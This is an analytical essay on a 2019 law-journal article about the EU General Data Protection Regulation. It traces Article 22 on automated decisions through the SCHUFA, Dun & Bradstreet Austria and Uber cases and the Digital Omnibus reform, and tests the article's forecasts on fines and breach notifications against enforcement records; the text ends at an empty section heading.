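# Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius on the EU General Data Protection Regulation

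## What the article is and what it argues

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive on 25 May 2018. It covers businesses, including many with no office in Europe, and most public bodies. Independent national regulators, called data protection authorities, enforce it. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) set out in *The European Union general data protection regulation* to explain the law to people who do not work with it, and to forecast how it would affect companies whose business depends on data.

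Chris Jay Hoofnagle teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley. According to his American Law Institute profile, he wrote a 2016 book on the privacy work of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Bart van der Sloot, of Tilburg University, specialises in privacy and Big Data, including data flows between Europe and the United States. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius has been professor of ICT and law at Radboud University since 2019. He wrote a 2015 book on behavioural targeting (advertising based on tracking what people do), and in 2018 he had an EU grant to research the risk of discrimination in automated decisions. According to a note on the article's first page, all three contributed equally.

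The article's intended audience widened after the preprint. Dissent (2018), in *Article*, a notice on the blog PogoWasRight, dates the preprint to 24 September 2018. Its abstract described it as an introduction for "U.S. lawyers and academics". The University of Amsterdam's record of *The European Union General Data Protection Regulation* (2019) has a later abstract, addressed to lawyers and academics "from in- and outside the EU". The journal *Information & Communications Technology Law* published the final version online on 10 February 2019 (volume 28, issue 1, pages 65–98), and a copy has been on the open repository arXiv since 2025. The final text still caters to American readers, often explaining European rules by their nearest US equivalents.

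### Whom and what the GDPR covers

The law's broad scope comes mostly from two definitions. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and processing as any operation on such data, from collection to erasure (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Personal data include names, IP addresses, tracking cookies and publicly available facts about a person. The data subject is the person whom the data are about. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and has most of the duties under the law. A processor is a firm that handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud provider.

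An organisation with an establishment in the EU has to comply with the GDPR wherever its computers are. One without an establishment there has to comply if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Nationality makes no difference, and small companies get no general exemption, because a firm with few staff can still hold sensitive data on millions of people. The GDPR doesn't cover national security, police work (which has its own directive) or purely personal or household activity. The household exception is narrow. The Court of Justice, the highest authority on the meaning of EU law, refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the surroundings of the house.

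Inside that territory, nobody may use personal data without satisfying two sets of rules. One is a list of six principles, which apply all at once:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller must obey the law, deal fairly with the data subject and be open about what happens to the data.
- Purpose limitation: the controller must name a specific purpose in advance and may not later use the data for an incompatible one.
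- Data minimisation: the controller may collect only what that purpose requires.
- Accuracy: the data must be correct enough for the purpose and, where necessary, up to date.
- Storage limitation: the controller may keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: the controller must protect the data against loss, damage and unauthorised use.

The GDPR's principles grew out of the fair information practices, which the United States first set out in the 1970s. The United States applied them seriously only to its own government and to credit reporting, while Europe extended them to nearly everyone.

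The other set of rules lists six legal grounds for processing, and the controller needs at least one. The data subject may have consented. The processing may be necessary for a contract with the data subject, or for a legal obligation, such as keeping tax records. It may be necessary to protect someone's vital interests (a hospital needs the medical history of an unconscious patient) or to carry out a public task. Or it may serve the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests and rights outweigh them. Sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, and transfers out of the EU need a further justification.

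The article's running example is a pizza-delivery service. The pizzeria asks for a customer's address in order to deliver the pizza, which is specific enough to satisfy purpose limitation. Under data minimisation, it may not ask about the customer's religion or politics, because it doesn't need that information for the delivery. It may give the driver the address without the customer's consent, because it cannot perform its contract otherwise. Ideally, it would delete the address after delivery, but it may keep it for a few months so that a returning customer doesn't have to repeat it. It may also post the customer a letter about a new menu on the ground of legitimate interests. Hoofnagle and colleagues think this would probably pass the balancing test, because the business has a fair reason to promote itself and using a stored name and address intrudes very little. The customer can still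 stop the letters at any time, because the right to object to direct marketing is absolute.

The customer gave the address for a delivery, so the pizzeria also has to consider whether using it to send a menu letter is compatible with that purpose. The example skips this step. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) lists the factors to weigh: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and the safeguards. A menu from the same shop would presumably pass. Selling the address list to a data broker would be much harder to defend, which is why the article treats purpose limitation as a threat to whole industries. Companies often discover uses for data only after they have them, and machine learning is meant to find patterns that nobody anticipated.

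The authors argue that consent is often the worst legal ground for processing personal data, although it looks like the easy option. Valid consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence does not count. The person must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and can then demand erasure. The six principles still apply when someone consents, so a customer who agrees to everything still has a right to have their data kept accurate and secure and eventually deleted. According to the article, many lawyers therefore advised their clients to rely on legitimate interests instead.

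### An old law with new enforcement

The article's central thesis is that the GDPR extends and refines the 1995 Directive, and that its main novelty is enforcement. The authors write that a company that already complied with the Directive would find the GDPR an evolution, not a revolution.

The older text supports the first half of this well. The Directive (European Union, 1995) has the same definition of personal data, except that the GDPR adds examples such as location data and online identifiers. Its Article 6 contains purpose limitation, accuracy and storage limits in very similar words, and its Article 7 gives the same six legal grounds, almost phrase for phrase. It also includes rights of access, correction and erasure, and a rule on automated decisions that is an earlier version of the GDPR's Article 22. The data protection officer, the in-house monitor whom many organisations must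 now appoint, has a precedent too. Under the Directive, member states could excuse a company from notifying the regulator of its processing if it appointed an independent "personal data protection official". The article understates its case when it presents the right to restrict processing (in effect, to pause it) as new, because the Directive already gave people a right to have data "blocked" when the processing broke the rules.

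Some changes go beyond refinement. The Directive applied to a controller outside Europe only if it used equipment in a member state. The GDPR applies if the controller serves or monitors people in the EU, which suits the internet far better. The right to data portability, which lets people move the data they gave one service to a rival, is new. Mandatory impact assessments in their present form are also new, as is the general duty to report data breaches, normally within 72 hours.

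The second half of the thesis starts from how the Directive failed in practice. As a directive, it only set goals for member states' own laws, and those laws differed. Some governments courted technology companies by offering the prospect of weak supervision, and many companies put their European headquarters in those countries. The Directive also left sanctions to each country, and some set maximum fines of a few thousand euros. A regulation applies directly in every member state, and the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

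Fines are only part of how the GDPR is enforced. The Directive required controllers to ensure compliance with the principles, and Article 5(2) of the GDPR also requires them to "be able to demonstrate" it. The article leaves this accountability rule out of its list of principles, but much of its argument about enforcement follows from the rule. Controllers must record what they process, why, who has access and for how long. They must also document every breach, including those they need not report. A regulator who opens an investigation can therefore begin with the company's own files. Non-profit groups can also bring complaints on people's behalf, so enforcement does not depend on individuals having the time and money to sue.

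Hoofnagle and colleagues concede that few companies had complied with the Directive, so rules that had existed for two decades were about to matter to most companies for the first time. This makes the article's message less reassuring than the word "evolution" suggests.

### The eight strategic implications

The article draws eight "strategic implications" from this reading. They mix statements about the law, which a reader can check against the text of the GDPR, with forecasts of how companies and regulators will behave.

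| | Implication | Law or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The GDPR is a framework for data governance: companies need a plan for collecting, using and destroying data. Some will discover how valuable their data are and use more of them. | The need for a plan is law; the increase in use is a forecast. |
| 2 | The GDPR puts privacy on a level with antitrust and anti-corruption law. Executives will stop treating violations like parking tickets, and companies will report many more breaches. | The penalties and reporting duties are law; the change in attitudes and the rise in reports are forecasts. |
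| 3 | Protection follows the data. Companies must vet their service providers and bind them by contract, which carries the rules to firms that feel the pressure from business partners, not from the state. | The contracts are law; their spread through the economy is a claim about behaviour. |
| 4 | Privacy officials gain a protected position inside companies and duties beyond loyalty to the employer. Their records will make violations harder to hide. | The position is law; the effect on enforcement is a forecast. |
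| 5 | Consent must meet a high standard, comparable to consent to medical treatment, and many rules still apply after a person has agreed. | Law. |
| 6 | The GDPR prefers systems that keep a human involved in decisions, and it insists on accurate data. | Law, as the authors interpret it. |
| 7 | The GDPR favours first parties, which deal with people directly, over third parties such as advertising networks, which get data through someone else's service. That could reshape internet commerce and make room for brokers who act for the data subject. | The heavier burden on third parties is an interpretation of the law; the commercial effect is a forecast. |
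| 8 | A period of experiment, opportunism and mistakes will follow, with a long struggle between regulators and companies such as Google and Facebook. | Forecast. |

The sixth is the hardest to place because the authors see a clear policy preference for human involvement but expect Article 22, the provision that most directly expresses it, to be little used in practice.

### Method and stated limits

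The article is a work of legal interpretation. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the GDPR together with its recitals (numbered paragraphs in the preamble that guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves), judgments of the Court of Justice, and opinions of the Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' joint advisory body under the Directive. They also compare the GDPR with US law and make predictions. They collected no data of their own. The few figures they cite come from other sources, sometimes the trade press, as with a report that breach notifications to the UK regulator had quadrupled.

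That method suits the claims about what the law requires, and readers can follow the footnotes to the relevant provision. It gives much less support to the claims about companies. The authors write that boards now discuss privacy, that many firms have revised their practices, and that the serious work in 2018 went on "under the hood" while customers saw only a flood of bad privacy notices. These claims are plausible coming from people who know the field, but they cite no evidence for them.

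They also wrote early, having seen at most about eight months of the GDPR in operation. One footnote gives 16 January 2018 as the end date of the research, but the year must be a mistake, because the text covers events of May and July 2018 and, according to another footnote, the authors checked their links on 16 January 2019.

Hoofnagle and colleagues acknowledge that their account is coarse. They focus on big themes, often give "rough summaries", omit details that could matter in legal practice, and tell lawyers who apply the GDPR to consult the law itself, along with guidance and cases. Their warning is justified, since their summary of the vital-interests ground mentions only the life of the data subject, as the Directive did, although the GDPR now covers other people too. The introduction also refers to "minimum 8-figure fines", while the chapter on enforcement correctly describes those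 sums as maximums.

In their conclusion, the authors identified the law's length and complexity, with 99 detailed provisions, as its main disadvantage. They did not predict whether the GDPR would improve fairness and respect for fundamental rights, writing that nobody could assess this until the law had applied for some time.

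## How the article reads the rules on automated decisions, and what courts and regulators decided

Hoofnagle and colleagues cover Article 22 in little more than a page, at the end of their chapter on the rights of data subjects. They start with profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or movements. Behavioural advertising and credit scoring fit this definition, and the authors say that businesses profile people all the time.

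Most profiling only has to satisfy the GDPR's general rules. Article 22 adds a stricter rule for decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

### What Article 22 prohibits

The provision gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which can be read in two ways. If it is only a right to object, a company may let software decide until somebody complains. If it is a prohibition, the company needs a valid exception before it starts, and a regulator can step in even if nobody has complained. The authors read it as a prohibition and note that many scholars do the same.

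There are three exceptions. A company may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The consent exception was new in the GDPR. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

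The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which a fully automated decision may use only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. (Article 22 also requires suitable safeguards in both cases, a requirement the article's summary leaves out.) The authors find it unclear how far the stricter rule covers data that can stand in for sensitive data. For example, a postal code is not sensitive data, but software can use it as a proxy for ethnicity where people of different ethnic origins live in different neighbourhoods.

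Controllers must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. A footnote in the paper places this duty in Article 12(2)(f), which does not exist. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the information unprompted, and Article 15 lets the data subject ask for it. The duty was less new than the authors suggest, because the 1995 Directive already gave people a right to know the logic behind automated decisions.

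The article describes the accuracy duty as a new and "explicit requirement" that a controller using profiling should choose appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. The wording on procedures and errors comes from recital 71, which isn't binding by itself. The binding accuracy principle in Article 5 doesn't mention statistical methods. Describing the recital's wording as a requirement was therefore too strong in 2019, although the Court of Justice later gave the recital more weight.

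### Jane, John and the missing human

The authors give an example of what they call a "straightforward" path to compliance. Jane applies to John for insurance. John may let software decide whether to insure her and on what terms, because this is necessary for a contract. He can protect her interests by running a phone line where she can ask a human to reconsider.

The example assumes that automated decision-making is necessary for the contract, which isn't obvious. John needs some decision before he can insure Jane, but he could have asked an employee to make it. If he sells life insurance and his software uses Jane's medical history, the contract exception is not enough, and he will normally need her explicit consent. The person who answers the phone must also have the power to change the result, or Jane's right to contest it will do little for her.

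John's software decides alone, but the authors think that much real-life automated decision-making supplements human judgment, and that these systems "appear to escape the prohibition". Their example is credit scoring, where the score "(in theory)" only helps a sales manager decide whether to grant credit. They add that the Directive's version of the rule had remained a "dead letter", and find it plausible that Article 22 will not be applied much either.

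This seems to conflict with the article's sixth strategic implication, the policy preference for human involvement, but both can be true. If a company can avoid Article 22 by putting an employee between the software and the customer, it has a legal reason to keep a human involved, and regulators will then find few violations. But the policy only works if the employee really decides, because someone who approves whatever the software recommends would satisfy the wording of Article 22 while defeating its purpose.

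European regulators had tried to prevent this. In guidelines of February 2018, they wrote that token human involvement does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Hoofnagle and colleagues mention in a footnote that the regulators interpret "solely" more favorably to the data subject. They don't discuss whether their forecast would hold if courts took a similar view.

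### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

A case closely resembling the credit-scoring example reached the Court of Justice (CJEU). It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells information on people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts their behaviour from how others in the group have behaved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The Court ruled on 7 December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply.

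In the case behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing such a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

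The Court answered yes. It applied three conditions, all of which have to be met:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this term broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and met this condition.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

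The Court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The person could not demand an explanation from the credit bureau, because the bureau would not have made an automated decision. The lender could not explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated it. Companies could therefore avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

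In reaching this result, the CJEU confirmed Hoofnagle and colleagues' reading of Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it. The Court also gave recital 71 more weight than its status would suggest, holding that a national law authorising automated decisions must require controllers to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. The article's phrase "explicit requirement" is therefore now nearly accurate for decisions based on such a law.

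The Court of Justice did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. Only one German provision might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that provision because it regulates the use of scores, not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges. The same provision forbids using scores calculated only from address data, which limits the crudest kind of postal-code proxy. The Court also left open the article's question of whether the stricter regime for sensitive data extends to proxies.

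### Who decides on a loan?

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan. A credit bureau calculates her score and sends it to the bank, where a loan officer signs the refusal letter. Whether the bureau or the bank made the decision depends on how the bank uses the score.

| How the bank uses the score | Who decides, on the article's 2019 reading | Who decides after SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|
| The officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score. | The officer. Article 22 appears not to apply. | The bureau, when it produces the score. Article 22 applies to it. |
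| The officer also studies payslips and often lends despite a low score. | The officer. Article 22 does not apply. | Probably still the officer, because the bank does not draw strongly on the score. |
| The bank's software rejects low scores automatically. | The bank. Article 22 applies to it. | The bureau, and probably the bank as well. |

The first row shows that the duty to comply now falls on the credit reference agency "rather than just on the lender", as the data protection lawyer Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The agency therefore needs its own exception, but it usually has no contract with the applicant. Because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", the agency might argue that the applicant's contract with the lender is enough, but it would still have to show that automated scoring is necessary for that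 contract. Otherwise it needs the applicant's explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring.

The Court reached this result by examining the score itself, which no human had assessed, rather than the lender's later decision. It did not decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. The article's point about the word "solely" therefore still holds for a company that builds its own software and has its own staff review the output. The article's own example no longer holds, at least where lenders follow the score as closely as the German court found, though a bureau can still dispute that its clients do so.

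### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a person can find out

A second case concerned the information that people can demand. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already provided enough information.

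CK challenged that refusal, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK on each factor and, for comparison, a set of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The court also noticed that the operator had turned CK down for poor credit, although the information the agency had given her showed that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" has to contain.

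On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for longer.

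A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria had a law that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, but the Court ruled that the law could not apply here.

Hoofnagle and colleagues quoted the phrase "meaningful information" but did not say what it required. Scholars disagreed at the time, and one paper in the article's footnotes, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, argues that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court has now recognised such a right, but enforcing it can be slow. More than five years after CK's victory in 2019, the courts were still establishing what the agency had to tell her.

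### The Uber fine

CK and OQ each wanted information about a single score, while the largest of the three cases concerned drivers' livelihoods. In that case, 171 French Uber drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, to France's data protection authority about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority handled the case. It fined Uber €824,990,000.

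The European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators cooperate, summarised the decision on 8 October 2026 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and had closed accounts permanently if the reviews stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority concluded that these were fully automated decisions in breach of Article 22, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since ended the violations and appealed. There is no final court ruling.

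If the findings stand, Uber's systems were already making the decisions alone in 2018, while the authors were writing, whereas the article's typical case is software that assists a human. The authors drew their examples from credit and insurance, where a company decides whether to accept a customer. A platform that manages thousands of workers through an app has a strong incentive to automate and may have no manager who knows the driver.

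Article 22 is clearly in use, but that does not quite refute Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who predicted only that it would not be applied *much*. Two judgments and one fine are poor evidence of how often it is applied, because these cases are prominent for having broken new ground. A proper test would count the complaints and decisions under Article 22 before all the national regulators and courts. It would also have to identify companies that added a human reviewer to stay outside the rule, since they would not appear in such a count.

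### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, nine months after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The package covers the GDPR, the rules on cookies and confidential communications, two laws on data sharing, a cybersecurity directive and the AI Act (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised savings at €5 billion by 2029. The EU split off the AI Act amendments because of deadlines in August 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave them final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

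The Commission's version of Article 22 would have replaced the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement that companies may take such decisions only in three situations, which match the existing exceptions. This would mostly have changed the presentation, since the Court already treats the provision as a prohibition with exceptions. The change to the contract exception was more substantial, because it would have let a company rely on the exception even if a human could have made the same decision. John could then have used his software on Jane's application without having to show why an employee could not assess it, so the article's example would have been as straightforward as the authors believed.

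Civil society groups objected to the proposals. The privacy organisation noyb called the GDPR proposals "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regards Article 22 as a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions and, in *The Digital Omnibus*, describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. A study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported in Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), concluded that the package would weaken employees' data protection rights.

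Supporters of reform think regulators have interpreted the GDPR too broadly. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) says their "maximalist readings" made reform necessary. It criticises the Council for cutting back the proposed changes to the law itself and adding to the recitals, which leaves more to the regulators' interpretation. The complaint is about GDPR reform in general, but it has some force on Article 22, because companies need to know what "necessary for a contract" means. Legislators could also settle this with a stricter rule, by requiring a company to show why a human could not decide.

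The governments did not take up the Commission's wording. The Council of the EU's presidency circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* on 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the text's apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had also wanted to change.

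The European Parliament had not agreed its position by 25 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Its members had many amendments to consider; noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 to the GDPR and cookie provisions. Parliament must settle its position before it can begin negotiations with the Council. For now, the 2016 wording of Article 22 continues to apply, as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

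## The article's forecasts against enforcement records and market studies

Hoofnagle and colleagues made most of their forecasts in passing, without dates or numbers. Their forecast about fines includes both, so it is the easiest to check.

### How high fines can go

The GDPR sets two ceilings on fines. For less serious violations, a regulator may fine a business up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. Most of these violations are organisational failures, such as not keeping records, not reporting a data breach or not building privacy into a system's design. For more serious violations, which cover the six principles, the rights of data subjects and transfers of data out of the EU, the ceiling is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher. The percentages set the ceiling only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a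 company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €20 million, two fifths of its turnover.

The article uses Facebook to illustrate the change. In 2017 the French regulator fined the company €150,000, the maximum then allowed, for tracking people for advertising. The authors calculate that under the GDPR the fine could rise to between €800 million and €1.6 billion, which is 2% and 4% of €40 billion. But Facebook's 2017 revenue was about $40 billion, or roughly €36 billion, so the range should have been about €720 million to €1.4 billion. Only the upper figure applies here, because tracking people without a valid legal ground breaks one of the six principles. The corrected maximum is still nearly 10,000 times the old one.

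### The fines that followed

The authors expected the first GDPR fines to "fall far short" of nine figures until regulators had built up a set of egregious cases, which "might take decades". These sums are maximums, despite the slip in the introduction, and the GDPR requires fines to be proportionate. The authors also pointed to American credit-reporting law, under which the credit bureau Equifax could in theory owe a 12-figure sum for a single leak. The largest penalty they could find under that law was $18 million, and a court had reduced it.

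The first fines were indeed smaller. In January 2019, weeks before the article appeared, France fined Google €50 million because Android's privacy information was unclear. DMA's *Google fined €50 million under GDPR* describes this as the first large fine under the law. But the first nine-figure fine came after about three years, not decades. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in the summer of 2021, and Ireland issued a fine of more than €1 billion in 2023.

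| Date | Company and country | Fine | Reason | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Amazon, Luxembourg | €746 million | Behavioural advertising without a valid legal ground | A court annulled the fine in March 2026. The regulator is preparing a new decision. |
| May 2023 | Meta, Ireland | €1.2 billion | Transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States | Meta announced an appeal. |
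| April 2025 | TikTok, Ireland | €530 million | Transfers of users' data to China | The High Court left the fine standing in June 2026. |
| September 2026 | Google, Ireland | €403 million | Unlawful and unfair use of location data | Too recent for a ruling. |

The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, more than any of these fines except Meta's. Uber has appealed. Even violations in the lower tier, where the ceiling is 2%, have led to nine-figure fines. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland DPA fines Meta €265 million* describes one that followed the exposure of data on 530 million Facebook users, where the main failings were in design and security.

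DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports €7.1 billion in fines since May 2018, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year. DLA Piper (2025) reported the same yearly sum for 2024, so the total is growing steadily. The €7.1 billion includes Amazon's fine, which a court has since annulled, and would be under €6.4 billion without it. It also includes some French fines under other laws and excludes fines that regulators kept confidential.

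Most of the money from fines comes from a handful of cases. Ireland accounts for €4.04 billion, and technology giants received nine of the ten largest fines. Luxembourg's total is €746.56 million, but without Amazon's fine it is only about half a million euros in nearly eight years. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected restraint, which was wrong for the giants but fairly accurate for ordinary companies in Luxembourg.

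### The contest with large companies

Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted, as their eighth implication, an "extended tussle" between regulators and companies such as Google and Facebook. They thought these companies would adopt practices that looked acceptable on the surface, because regulators would pursue them however well they complied. On the day the GDPR became enforceable, noyb, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems' group, filed complaints against Google, Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook.

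Google's location-data case took most of a decade. Some of the complaints behind it date from 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2020) opened its inquiry on 4 February 2020, after consumer organisations in several countries had complained. The fine came more than six and a half years later. Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covered Google's conduct only up to February 2020, and that Google said it had since changed the policies in question. A fine this late may deter future violations, but it does little for the people whose movements Google recorded in 2018.

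Amazon's case is back with the Luxembourg regulator after five years. A lower court upheld the fine in March 2025, but a higher court annulled it on 12 March 2026. According to the regulator's own account (CNPD, 2026), the higher court agreed that Amazon could not base its behavioural advertising on legitimate interests and had not informed people properly, but annulled the fine because of a Court of Justice ruling that came after the 2021 decision. The regulator now has to examine whether Amazon was at least negligent.

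The regulator's president, Tine Larsen, said in August that it was working on this question and on whether the penalty was proportionate. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026) reports that Larsen thought it too early to give a date for a new decision. The annulment gives some support to the authors' view that large fines would depend on serious wrongdoing, "rather than accident or simple noncompliance". A violation alone is not enough for a fine, but negligence is, and that is a lower standard than the quotation suggests. Amazon had changed its practices before the court hearing, so the regulator obtained compliance even though it lost the fine.

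A fine may also matter less to a company than the order that comes with it. Ireland's regulator told TikTok to make its data transfers to China lawful within six months or suspend them. The High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but sent the suspension order back to the regulator. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that TikTok can keep transferring the data in the meantime, which is what matters to its business.

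The Data Protection Commission (2023) found that Meta had unlawfully continued to send Facebook data to the United States after a Court of Justice judgment on such transfers. It fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers within five months. Less than two months after the decision was announced, the European Commission adopted a new framework for sending data to the United States, which gave companies another legal basis for transfers. The article's Facebook calculation covers only fines, so it omits the suspension order, which could have interrupted the service.

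The article explains that a company's main regulator is the one in the country where it has its European headquarters, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. The authors expected cooperation between regulators to create "scary dynamics" for companies. Ireland now leads Europe in the value of its fines, but this is partly because it supervises the largest companies, so it is hard to judge from that total how strict its regulator is.

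In November 2026, Italy fined Meta €805 million over a Facebook feature that looked through the photo galleries on Android phones to suggest pictures to post. The investigation had begun only 16 months earlier, in July 2025, according to Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026). The regulator relied on a provision of Italy's Privacy Code that requires consent before a company reads information stored on a phone. That provision belongs to the EU's separate regime for confidential communications, under which Italy does not have to leave the case to Ireland. The fine therefore shouldn't count as a clear example of GDPR enforcement, although it involves the same regulators and companies.

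Italy's Facebook fine shows unusually clearly how far a fine can stay below the maximum. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows*, the maximum was €6.84 billion. The regulator started at €700 million and added €105 million because of Meta's conduct. The total of €805 million is about 12% of the maximum, or 6% if Meta complies and pays half.

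### Breach notices as punishment

The authors thought that breach notices would hurt companies more than fines and would be the main "punishment" they experienced. They had good reason to expect many notices, because the GDPR's definition of a breach includes any accidental loss of personal data or unauthorised access to it. A company that loses a list of customers' email addresses may have to report it. The article calls the 72-hour reporting deadline "uncomfortably" quick.

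The breach notices did come in large numbers. DLA Piper's 2026 survey found an average of 443 a day (about 160,000 a year) across the European Economic Area and the UK, up 22% from 363 a day the year before. The count is approximate because some countries publish no figures and the firm extrapolated from others' partial-year data. The rise is weak evidence about the GDPR itself, because the law's definition of a breach has not changed. DLA Piper suggests that more cyberattacks, media attention and newer laws with their own reporting duties may have contributed.

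The article's claim that a breach notice is a punishment is more doubtful. A company must tell the people affected only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Otherwise it reports only to the regulator, which takes staff time and may lead to awkward questions but need not lose it any customers. A company that reports a breach can also still be fined. In September 2018 Meta reported a breach that affected about 29 million Facebook accounts, about 3 million of them in Europe. The regulator opened two inquiries as a result, and six years later it fined Meta €251 million (SCL, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta €251 Million*, 2024). The case fits the article's other argument about enforcement, that the duty to document failures gives regulators evidence.

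Breaches can also lead to claims for compensation, an area where the authors saw little new in the GDPR. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that fear or annoyance can count as damage, but people have to prove that they felt it and that the violation caused it. In the case of a man whose financial information was sent by post to a stranger, Ireland's Supreme Court said that awards for this kind of distress would be "very, very modest". Such an award would matter little to a company that loses one person's letter, but the same sum paid to each of a million customers could exceed most fines.

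The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would ease reporting by requiring companies to report only breaches likely to cause high risk and giving them 96 hours to do so. DLA Piper attributes the proposal to regulators being "inundated" with notices and wanting to concentrate on serious incidents. If the proposal becomes law, the number of notices will probably fall sharply, whatever happens to the number of breaches.

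### Complaints and the regulators' workload

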